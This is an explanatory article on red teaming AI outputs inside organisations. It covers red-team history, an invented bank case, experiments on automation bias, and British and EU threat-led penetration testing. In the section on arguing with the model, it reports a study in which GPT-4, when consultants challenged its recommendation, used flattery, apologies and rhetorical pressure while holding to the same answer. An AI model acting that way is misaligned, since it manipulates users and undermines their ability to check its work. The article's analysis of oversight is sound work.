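# Red teaming of AI outputs inside organisations

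## What it means to red team an AI output

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to attack its own systems, plans or conclusions to find faults. Armies, intelligence agencies and computer security departments have used such groups for decades. Red teaming an AI output applies this practice to text, analysis or code that an AI model has written and that somebody intends to act on. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting it from patterns learned in training.

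The mistakes that matter most here are confident errors, which are wrong outputs stated with no sign of doubt, so the wording gives the reader no reason to check. People make them too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) cites the Chilcot Inquiry's finding that officials making Britain's case for the Iraq war stated the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction with "misleading and unjustified certainty". The Ministry sees a strong argument that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis. Nobody can test that claim about the past, but experiments can test whether red teaming works on the confident errors of machines.

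### Where the name comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The red team took shape in the United States during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red side played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began to use red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same work. Today a cyber red team tries to break into its employer's or client's network, with permission, and reports how it got in.

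There is also an older tradition of attacking conclusions rather than defences. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, count among its ancestors the Roman Catholic Church's devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a conclusion whatever he believes. Governments have found this role hard to establish. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the CIA's director, William Colby, proposed a standing mechanism for challenging American intelligence analysis, but no decision to create one followed, according to Marchio's *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*. The CIA revived the idea with its Red Cell after the attacks of September 2001. The US Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question the assumptions in their own side's plans.

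AI developers took up the term last. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. According to Singh and colleagues, it first looked for security holes and later also for offensive and false content. In 2022 DeepMind used a language model to generate test cases that exposed bad behaviour in the model being tested. That year OpenAI also brought in experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic had crowdworkers write prompts that drew harmful replies. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON held a public contest against models from eight developers. Two months later President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked by his successor, that defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

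By then the term had a wide range of uses. In *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes red-teaming as mature and well understood in cybersecurity but "fuzzier" in AI. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, it leaves open whether the term is the right one. The list of questions in the survey *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) begins with what the working definition is and what counts as success. Majumdar and colleagues are more critical, arguing that a broad exercise in critical thinking has narrowed, in AI, to a search for flaws in the model. They argue from history and practice, without measurements, but the history supports them. The older use, attacking a conclusion that an organisation is about to rely on, is the one that applies to an AI output.

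### An invented example

The following case is invented and deliberately ordinary. A bank's security team receives a notice about a newly found flaw in a common piece of software that could let an attacker take control of any machine running it. An analyst gives an LLM the notice and the bank's list of installed software, and asks whether the flaw affects the bank's payment servers. The model answers firmly that it does not, because the faulty component is not installed on them.

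The answer is wrong because the component is inside a package that the bank bought from another supplier, and the bank's list records the package but not its contents. The analyst finds the answer clear and closes the ticket, leaving the servers open to attack. Careful reading alone would not reveal the error, because the answer identifies the right flaw and the right component, and its conclusion follows from the list. The model did not flag the possibility that the list was incomplete.

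### Four features of output review

Output review is adversarial checking of what a model has produced, before or soon after the organisation relies on it. Four features together set it apart.

Red teaming an AI output targets one particular output. A reviewer at the bank asks whether this answer about these servers is true, not how good the model is at such questions in general. American law already requires red teams that target a single conclusion. Under the U.S. Code, the head of each national security laboratory must use "red teams" of experts in the laboratory's assessments of the safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness of a nuclear weapon type. These experts examine a judgement rather than try to break into a system.

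The reviewer is someone who did not produce the output. With an LLM, this also has to rule out the person who wrote the question, since the analyst chose what to ask and which list to supply, and the error came from the list. The weapons red teams must include experts from both of the other laboratories. For intelligence reports, the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* makes someone answerable for the quality of finished products and bars that person from direct involvement in producing them. A US military doctrine note, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, goes further and recommends red teams that are "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, so that the same habits do not shape both the analysis and the criticism. The note is not binding,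 and it is based on reasoning about institutions rather than on a trial.

The reviewer's task is to show that the output is wrong. At the bank, she would assume that the payment servers *are* affected and ask how that could be so. She would soon look beyond the text, by asking the supplier what the package contains or by scanning the servers. If she tries hard and fails to show that the answer is wrong, the bank has evidence for it that a second reading would not have provided.

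Finally, the result can stop or change the use of the output. The ticket stays open until the reviewer has finished, or she can reopen it. If she can only send her doubts to the analyst, and he decides what to do with them, she is commenting on the output rather than red teaming it. This is also why the definition includes "soon after". If she finds the component an hour after the analyst closed the ticket, the bank can still repair the servers that afternoon, whereas a finding in an annual report would only record the incident.

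### What output review is not

AI red teaming usually means testing a model before release. Testers write prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and the developer uses what they find to improve the system. This overlaps with output review, since false statements count as bad behaviour. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* includes failures that well-meaning users run into as well as those that attackers cause, and the DEF CON contestants looked for factual errors among other things. The main difference is who chooses the question. A tester picks one that is likely to make the model fail, and counts a wrong answer as a success. In output review, someone has already asked a question because they needed the answer, and the reviewer has to check whether the answer, which is probably right, is wrong this time. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for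 normal users". The bank's analyst is a normal user, and no amount of testing by the developer could have covered the gap in his list.

Quality assurance compares work with a standard fixed in advance. At the bank, it might confirm that the answer names the flaw, cites the notice and carries a date, and the wrong answer would pass all three checks. Such checks take little effort and catch many errors, but only the kinds somebody foresaw. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about military red teams, arguing that standardising them into a checklist would make them less useful in confused situations.

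Model validation and audit are also related to red teaming, and bank regulation describes them most clearly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American bank regulators to replace guidance from 2011, describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and its limits. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If the bank had validated its LLM on old security notices and found it right 97 times in 100, that result would be useful, but the analyst still would not know whether today's answer was wrong. Under the guidance, internal auditors generally do not repeat the validation. They judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. An auditor at the invented bank could find that the procedure was sound and that staff had followed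 it, even though the servers were still exposed.

The same guidance describes "effective challenge", a principle that output review can adopt almost unchanged. It means critical review by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The independence and the standing match two of the four features above. However, the regulators apply the principle to models over their whole life, not to single answers. They also exclude generative AI from the guidance as too new and fast-changing, and ask banks to work out suitable controls for it under their general risk management. A bank that reviewed its LLM's answers in this way would be extending the principle by analogy.

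That leaves human approval, in which a person must sign off each output before anyone uses it. Many organisations would say this already gives them what output review is meant to provide, and it is a good first test of the definition.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that at the bank every such ticket goes to a manager, who skims the answer and signs. She did not write the answer, she is looking at one particular output, and she can stop its use by refusing to sign. But she lacks the task, because nobody has asked her to show that the answer is wrong. Skimming could not show it anyway, since this wrong answer reads the same as a right one would. So this is approval, and adding a line about scepticism to her job description would not turn it into output review. She is not attacking the answer if she would take the same steps whether she hoped it was true or suspected it was false. A manager who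 phoned the supplier to ask what was in the package would be doing output review, whatever her title.

The other case is a colleague who puts the question to a second model. He did not produce the first answer, and he is at least looking for errors. If the second model agrees and he stops there, he has only another opinion based on the same incomplete list, and both models can be wrong for the same reason. If it disagrees, he has something to investigate but does not yet know which answer is right. A reviewer may use a rerun as a quick check. It becomes part of output review when somebody follows up the disagreement with evidence from outside the two models and when the outcome can keep the ticket open. A colleague who reruns the question out of curiosity and just mentions the result in conversation meets neither condition.

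Whether a firm red teams its AI outputs depends on what people do, so it is hard to tell from an organisation chart. A team with "red" in its name may only read and approve outputs, while an engineer at another firm with no such title may find one bad answer a week by trying to break it.

### What would count as success

Three terms are enough to judge how good a reviewer is. A *finding* is a fault that she has recorded and reported. A suspicion she keeps to herself is not a finding, because nobody can act on it. Her *hit rate* is the share of the real errors that she flags. If ten of the answers she reviews in a month are wrong and she flags six of them, her hit rate is 60 per cent. A *false alarm* is a correct answer that she flags as wrong. False alarms matter because a reviewer who objected to everything would have a perfect hit rate but be useless. The bank's engineers would waste time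 searching for components that were not there, and would soon stop listening to her. The bank cannot calculate her hit rate from her findings alone, because they do not include the errors she missed.

The Ministry of Defence has moved away from formal red teams because they take time to assemble, resources are often short and events may outrun them. Earlier editions of its guidance centred on independent teams, but the 2021 handbook mainly promotes a "red team mindset", a set of quick habits that people apply to their own work. The Ministry's worry is more pressing with an LLM, which can answer hundreds of questions in the time a team needs to examine one. But an analyst who applies the mindset to his own question lacks the independence that the lawmakers and doctrine writers worked to secure, and the bank is left relying on the person who has just found the answer clear.

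Appointing a separate reviewer is therefore an expense that needs a better justification than the long history of the name. The bank already has a careful analyst and a manager who signs, and it could still miss the component inside the package even with a validated model and a clean audit. The justification depends on whether a reviewer appointed to be sceptical catches confident errors that ordinary checking misses.

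## Why ordinary checking misses confident errors

An ordinary checker reads an output, compares it with what they already know, and looks further if something seems wrong. This works fairly well between colleagues, because people who are guessing tend to hedge or stay vague, and experienced managers learn to read such work more closely. The wording of an LLM's answer gives much weaker clues to its reliability. In several experiments, doctors and consultants who received wrong advice from an AI followed it often enough to do markedly worse.

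### Why a wrong answer can sound like a right one

An LLM writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step which continuation is likely given the question and the text so far. Much of its training text, such as manuals and reference works, states things plainly, so the model is likely to write firm sentences. If a fact appeared many times in training, the likely continuation is usually true, but if the fact hardly appeared, the model still produces a continuation, often in the same firm tone.

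Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days for which she gives an 80 per cent chance. An LLM's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer internally or how certain its wording sounds. A model can state an answer firmly despite assigning it a low probability, and users rarely see that probability.

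The way developers score their models could add to the problem. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, and a model has a one-in-four chance of being right on each of 100 hard questions. Guessing every time earns about 25 points and admitting ignorance every time earns none, so a developer who wants a high score will end up with a model that guesses. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guesses would earn about minus 50, and admitting ignorance would score higher. This example shows the incentive but doesn't measure how much of any model's false confidence comes from it.

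Readers may then make their own error by treating detail as a sign of accuracy. A colleague who gives a clause number and a date has usually looked them up, because inventing them would take effort and he might lose his job for it. An LLM can produce an invented date as easily as a real one. This explanation is only an inference, and there is little direct evidence on it from medicine, where most of the experiments were done. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that fluent and assured language makes doctors more likely to accept bad advice, but none of the studies he found tested this directly.

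Better calibration would help with only some confident errors. The hypothetical bank's LLM drew the conclusion that its incomplete list supported, and a perfectly calibrated model might have been just as confident.

### What wrong advice does to expert readers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available evidence contradicts it. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) divides it into acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The bank's case has elements of both, because the analyst accepted a wrong answer and so nobody repaired the servers.

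The best-known measurement comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had simulated. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

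Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. The three groups scored almost the same with correct suggestions, so a hospital could have learned very little from those scores about which of them could still grade images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

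According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI. The fall is therefore the difference between reading with good advice and reading with bad advice, and part of it may be due to the good advice helping. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce, and that no patient depended on the readings. The net effect of these differences is unclear, because frequent errors might have made the radiologists more careful, while the lack of consequences might have made them less careful. The experiment is good evidence that specialists follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would do so in a working clinic.

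Sánchez also describes a smaller study that did compare readings with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both ways. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI. The study is small and its organisers deliberately included many errors, but it is important evidence about omissions, because the readers had no wrong statement to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made people less accurate than they were without it.

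*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that, unlike the evidence above, involved a modern LLM writing in sentences. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and the physicians could also use their normal reference sources. Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

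The physicians with clean recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with the altered set averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On whether the physician's top diagnosis was right, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

The averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affected the diagnosis in its own case, because three of the six cases in the altered set contained no planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its top diagnosis was right on only about 62 per cent of the other three. NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors, also reports that roughly 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians may never have seen the planted errors.

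The course on AI did not protect these physicians, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also took place in one country and used written cases instead of patients, and its report is a preprint. Still, some conditions favoured the physicians, who knew the subject, had recently studied the faults of LLMs, and could ignore the recommendations altogether.

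Awe of machines does not fully explain these errors. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. If that holds outside medicine, a notice saying that an AI wrote the text will do little to make people read it critically. The problem seems to have been taking advice under uncertainty, and using LLMs greatly increases the amount of advice an organisation's staff take.

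### When readers do catch the error

Some readers resist wrong advice well. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases in text form, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and one with an estimate that did not, and each resident saw only one version. Early-stage residents recommended the right management for 77.3 per cent of the cases with a sound estimate and 45.3 per cent of those with a misleading one. In cases where the patient had cancer, their accuracy dropped from 92 to 48 per cent. Advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, were nearly as accurate with misleading estimates (89.3 per cent) as with sound ones (90.7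 per cent).

The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from one to five. The advanced residents gave misleading estimates a median of one, so they had noticed that these were wrong. The early-stage residents gave misleading estimates a median of three and sound ones a four. They seem to have felt some doubt about the misleading estimates, but they often followed them anyway. In output review, this is like a reviewer suspecting an error but not reporting it as a finding.

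The advanced residents did much better than the very experienced radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested, most likely because the errors they were shown were easier to see. The case text described the findings in words, and the misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew how those findings normally rank could see the contradiction. The radiologists had to interpret a mammogram before they could tell that it contradicted the answer they were given. The study of residents had only ten in each group and used cases written by an LLM and edited by two radiologists, so it cannot establish that seniority is a reliable defence. It does suggest that knowledge helps most when the evidence against an answer is presented alongside it.

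Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI support does well in screening but hardly helped doctors with complex written cases in one trial. In a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, with no loss of specificity. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the complex written cases in a trial with 50 doctors. The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent.

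In screening, the AI marks a spot on an image and the radiologist can look at that spot. In open-ended diagnosis, the AI supplies a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since the trial did not measure why the doctors failed to benefit. If he is right, the doctors had trouble telling good advice from bad, so they could follow a wrong answer or reject a right one. Telling staff to trust the model less would then lead them to follow fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

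Most outputs an organisation would want to review are more like the written diagnosis than the marked spot. A legal argument, a market analysis or a claim about payment servers arrives as a finished conclusion, and the evidence that could refute it is usually elsewhere. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. This weakens ordinary checking, because people then check least where an error would be hardest to find.

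Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Ordinary checking nearly always follows that order, because the checker starts with the finished answer.

An outside signal can make reviewers somewhat more doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two physicians with AI training, split into two groups, worked through six cases with recommendations that contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that combined the scores of three different LLMs. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The gain could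 be quite small, and because both groups received the errors, the trial cannot show how much harm the errors still caused.

### Arguing with the model

Business consultants have shown the same weakness. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which Harvard's D3 Institute revisits in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). One task, a brand strategy case, required the consultants to combine spreadsheet figures with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed the clues. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 per cent answered correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent of those using GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who used it after a short introduction to writing prompts.

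Unlike the mammogram study, this experiment had an unaided group, so the loss is real. On a different task, product innovation, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster and graders rated their work about 32 per cent higher. The consultants had no obvious way to tell which task GPT-4 would help with and which it would make worse.

A conscientious user might question the model. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study that logged BCG consultants doing this while they used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants asked for justification, the replies added statistics supporting the original recommendation. When they pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If they persisted, the replies used a wider mix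 of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly rapport.

Accounts of the study give different numbers. Walsh reports 4,339 prompts and 72 consultants who tried to validate the output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI, a training company, says that 244 used the AI and counts 132 attempts at validation. Probably 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it, but none of these accounts confirms that. It is also unclear whether the 4,339 prompts came from the 72 (about 60 each) or from all 244 (about 18 each).

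The evidence supports a narrower claim than the conclusion of Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Walsh describes the tactics in the replies but doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Downes criticises the study for using GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and doubts that the task had a correct answer.

Some evidence points the other way. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical LLM. That figure excludes any errors that no cardiologist noticed. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the fabrications, and the model corrected itself when they asked about one. This suggests that not every model defends its mistakes as GPT-4 did.

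The practical lesson holds despite the doubts about the study. A reply in the same conversation is more output from the same model, and it adds no new evidence unless somebody checks it elsewhere. If the bank's analyst had asked his LLM whether it was sure, it could have given a longer account of the same incomplete list. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, which for the analyst would have meant asking the supplier.

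### An error that reached a court

In the Sullivan & Cromwell case of April 2026, several ordinary safeguards failed in turn. The law firm's staff did not follow its policies on AI use, and errors from an AI entered a court filing. The firm's citation review then missed the errors, and opposing counsel found them.

A policy works only if people follow it when they are busy, and a later check is supposed to catch the errors that get through when they don't. Here the later check should have suited the problem, since a reader can look up a citation without redoing the legal argument. It failed anyway, which suggests that having a review step doesn't guarantee that reviewers will look for faults.

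Opposing counsel, by contrast, had not written the filing, had every reason to show that it was wrong, and could present what they found to the court. Output review works under similar conditions, except that opposing counsel worked for the other side and found the errors after the damage was done. Most of an organisation's outputs never get such a reader, and in the bank's case nobody was paid to prove the analyst wrong.

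Public cases cannot show that outsiders catch errors that insiders miss, because an error can enter the public record only after it has left the firm and someone has noticed it. If a junior lawyer deletes a false citation before filing, no court hears of it. Errors that nobody notices also go unrecorded.

We cannot calculate how often internal checking fails from the number of court cases, however large. We would need to know how many errors entered the drafts and how many the firms removed, and the courts see neither figure. A rise in cases could mean that checking had got worse, that more lawyers were using AI, or that judges and opponents had started looking for errors. In the experiments with doctors, the researchers could calculate failure rates because they had planted the errors themselves.

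## How cyber red teams work and what they have achieved

Computer security offers a long record of people paid to find an organisation's faults, and regulators and auditors have written much of it down.

There is strong published evidence that cyber red teams find faults, mixed evidence on whether organisations then fix them, and very little evidence on whether those organisations suffer fewer breaches as a result. Each claim needs its own support. For example, a red team that reports the same unlocked door every year shows that it can find faults, but not that the organisation fixes them or has fewer breaches.

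### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 without warning the people whose networks it would test. A red team from the National Security Agency played hackers working for a hostile state, using tools that anyone could download. Within days the team had broken into Defense Department networks, including those of US Pacific Command. Few defenders recognised the attack. The exercise also showed that no single office was responsible for defending all of the department's networks.

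In December 1998 the department set up a joint task force to do that, and the task force was an ancestor of today's US Cyber Command. The exercise deserves only part of the credit. In February 1998 intruders broke into military computers while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and officials at first suspected an Iraqi attack. Investigators traced the break-in to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli hacker. Officials might have dismissed either the exercise or the break-in on its own, and we cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision to create the task force.

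Exercises that change nothing also rarely become famous. Eligible Receiver shows that a test can change an institution, but not how often tests do. Estimating that requires evidence from programmes that test many organisations year after year.

### How a threat-led penetration test works

A threat-led penetration test is an authorised simulated attack on an organisation's live systems, modelled on the attackers it is likely to face. In Britain, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have used a scheme called CBEST for these tests since 2014. It covers large banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that process payments and trades for others. The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, sets out who does what.

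The European Union has a similar system. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks published a common framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could choose to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that authorities select to carry out such tests, normally at least once every three years. The ECB has since updated TIBER-EU to match DORA.

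Suppose the British regulators ask the invented bank to take a CBEST test, perhaps as part of routine supervision or after an incident. The bank could also have volunteered. The work begins with scoping, in which the bank names the services that customers and markets depend on, such as payments, and identifies the systems behind each one. The parties then agree what a simulated attacker should try to do to those systems. Starting from services keeps the test on faults that could hurt customers, so the testers do not spend months listing minor configuration errors.

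The bank also appoints a control group, whose members are the only staff who know about the test. Under the guide, the group should include a few senior people at the top of the chain for escalating security incidents, and usually one expert for each system under test. A coordinator manages the project and needs the regulators' approval to add or remove a member. If the group knows or suspects that the test's secrecy has been breached, it must tell the regulators immediately.

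Secrecy makes the result more informative, because security staff who knew the dates would watch more closely than usual, and the bank would learn only how they perform when they expect an attack. The seniority of the control group probably also makes the test safer. A defender who spots the attack and wants to disconnect the payment system has to refer the decision to senior staff, at least one of whom knows that the attackers are contractors.

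The bank hires an independent company to study it from outside, as an attacker would, and produce threat intelligence. The company profiles the groups likely to target the bank, gathers the information those groups could find about its services, and turns the results into scenarios. For example, a criminal gang might get in through a supplier, or an employee might misuse his access. According to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), testers in 2025 most often played state-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Using evidence about real attackers leaves testers less free to rely on the attack they know best, and makes it harder for the bank's managers to dismiss a successful attack as far-fetched.

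A testing company then carries out the scenarios against the live systems. It agrees with the bank beforehand how to control the risks, since a mistake could interrupt real payments. During the attack, the testers report regularly on their progress, and the intelligence company can give them new information. At the end, the testers write up their findings and assess how well the bank detected and responded to the attack.

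Once the attack is over, the defenders can learn what happened. Under TIBER-EU and DORA, they go back through it with the testers, who explain each step while the defenders say what they could see at the time and how they interpreted it. The two sides can also try variations on the original attack. Practitioners call this joint work purple teaming, because it combines the red attackers and the blue defenders. A list of findings shows the bank which weaknesses the attackers used, but the replay can also show why nobody responded to an alert. CBEST also includes a debrief, at which the intelligence and testing companies give the regulators their feedback on the test.

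In the closing phase, the bank completes a remediation plan, which sets out how and when it will fix each problem the test found. The regulators supervise the plan and the bank's work on it. They see the test documents, normally without redactions, so the bank cannot simply ignore an embarrassing report. Under DORA, the authority also issues an attestation that the firm ran the test according to the rules, but this does not certify that the firm's networks are secure.

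The main weakness in this arrangement is that the bank chooses and pays the companies that attack it. Testers who hope for repeat business might test a client less rigorously. CBEST counters this by requiring banks to use accredited companies and by letting the regulators see the whole process. In the 2025 report, the regulators also strongly encourage firms to change provider between tests and promise closer scrutiny of those that have not. They say that changing provider gives firms a wider range of techniques and makes them less dependent on any one provider, but it should also reduce the commercial pressure on testers. DORA allows some firms to use their own staff as testers, but those firms must bring in outside testers for every third test. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must always use outside testers.

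### What British testers keep finding

The regulators publish the common results of CBEST tests without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), a letter to the senior managers responsible for cyber security, drew on more than 400 findings from 20 firms. The 2023 and 2024 editions do not give the number of tests behind them. The 2025 edition, published in January 2026, covers 13 assessments.

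Many of the weaknesses in the three most recent of these editions are nearly the same.

| Weakness | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | Credentials in internal stores that staff could easily reach | Passwords in plain text and credentials on internal file shares | Credentials in spreadsheets and open file shares |
| Excessive access | Accounts with more access than their users or programs needed | Too few restrictions on administrator accounts | Too few restrictions on administrator and service accounts |
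| Poorly divided networks | Corporate networks with too little internal separation | "Flat" networks, with development and live systems connected | Development and live systems still connected at some firms |
| Weak monitoring | Missing activity logs, or logs that firms deleted too soon | Badly tuned detection tools and failure to notice data leaving | Badly tuned detection tools and failure to notice data leaving |
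| Public clues for attackers | Technical details in job descriptions and on social media | Sensitive details in job descriptions on social media | Sensitive details in job descriptions or on social media |

The regulators call the basic precautions against these faults cyber hygiene, and in 2023 they described weaknesses in corporate networks as a recurring issue. If a network has no internal divisions, an attacker who steals one employee's password can move from that person's computer towards the payment system.

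In 2024 the regulators reported that some firms detected the testers but could not contain them. Some also lacked a separate channel for discussing the incident, so an attacker inside the network could have watched the defenders coordinate their response.

The 2023 edition also lists successes. Some firms had divided their networks well, chosen passwords that resisted cracking, or removed the testers before they could affect important services. Firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. These results make the tests more credible, because regulators would learn little about which defences work from a test that every firm failed.

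Firms' self-assessments seem to have improved faster than their test results. As part of CBEST, firms rate their own ability to collect and use threat intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, their lowest scores were for planning and carrying out intelligence work. In 2025, most firms rated carrying it out as their strongest area, and scores beat the firms' targets in every area, but testers were still finding passwords in spreadsheets. Both results can be true because threat intelligence is only one part of security, but a board that saw only the self-assessment would have had little reason to expect such basic weaknesses.

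The CBEST reports are strong evidence that red teams find faults, because a tester who reaches a system has shown that an attacker could reach it too. However, the reports do not show what share of faults the testers find, because each test follows only a few scenarios over a limited period and can miss other faults.

The counts in the reports are not much help in measuring progress because they measure different things. The 2021 figure is 400 findings, while the 2025 edition counts 469 successful tactics, meaning steps in the simulated attacks that worked. A single fault can allow several successful steps, so the higher number could reflect the way the regulators counted.

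### Quick fixes and their causes

In the 2025 edition, the regulators warn that quick remediation "often leaves underlying weaknesses unaddressed". For example, testers might find a spreadsheet of passwords on a shared drive. The bank can delete it that afternoon and close the finding. But if staff made the spreadsheet because several of them share an account and have no convenient, approved place to keep its password, somebody will soon make another.

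The regulators list poor asset management, weak identity controls and inadequate oversight of suppliers as typical causes. At the invented bank, repairing the payment servers would not fix the incomplete software list, so the next question about a hidden component could get the same wrong answer.

The regulators therefore advise firms to plan remediation to reduce risk, not only to complete technical tasks. A firm should check that each fix works in operation and has reduced the firm's exposure. Risk managers and internal auditors should oversee the work. The regulators also ask firms to respond to the strategic recommendations in a test report, which are easier to postpone than a software update.

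This is sensible advice, but the thematic reports do not include figures on how many findings firms have fixed, how long the fixes took, or how many failed a later check. The regulators supervise the remediation plans, so they are well placed to find out. Until they publish these figures, outsiders can only infer from the recurring weaknesses that something may be going wrong.

The same weaknesses could recur in CBEST's annual reports even if every tested firm fixed them, because the regulators choose firms for each cycle and those tested in 2025 may be largely different from those tested in 2024. If 60 firms all kept passwords in spreadsheets and a different 20 were tested each year, that weakness would appear in three annual reports in a row, even if each firm fixed it for good after its test.

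The reply is a good defence of the firms that have taken a test, but other firms may not be learning from the results. The regulators publish the findings so that other firms can correct the same faults before an attacker or a tester finds them. A firm that took its first test in 2025 could already have read in two earlier editions that job descriptions were giving away technical details. If firms wait for their own test before acting, the published findings achieve much less than the regulators intend.

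Some faults may also recur because systems change. A bank that divided its network properly in 2022 might buy a smaller bank in 2024 and connect the two networks in a hurry, bringing the fault back even though nobody ignored the original finding. However, firms hire people, buy companies and replace software all the time, so a fix that lasts only until the next change has probably not addressed the cause.

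Harder tests could also hide progress. If the testers improve as fast as the defenders, they will keep getting in even as the defences get better. This may well be true of the most sophisticated attacks, but it is a poor explanation for passwords stored in plain text, because whether a firm stores them that way doesn't depend on the testers' skill.

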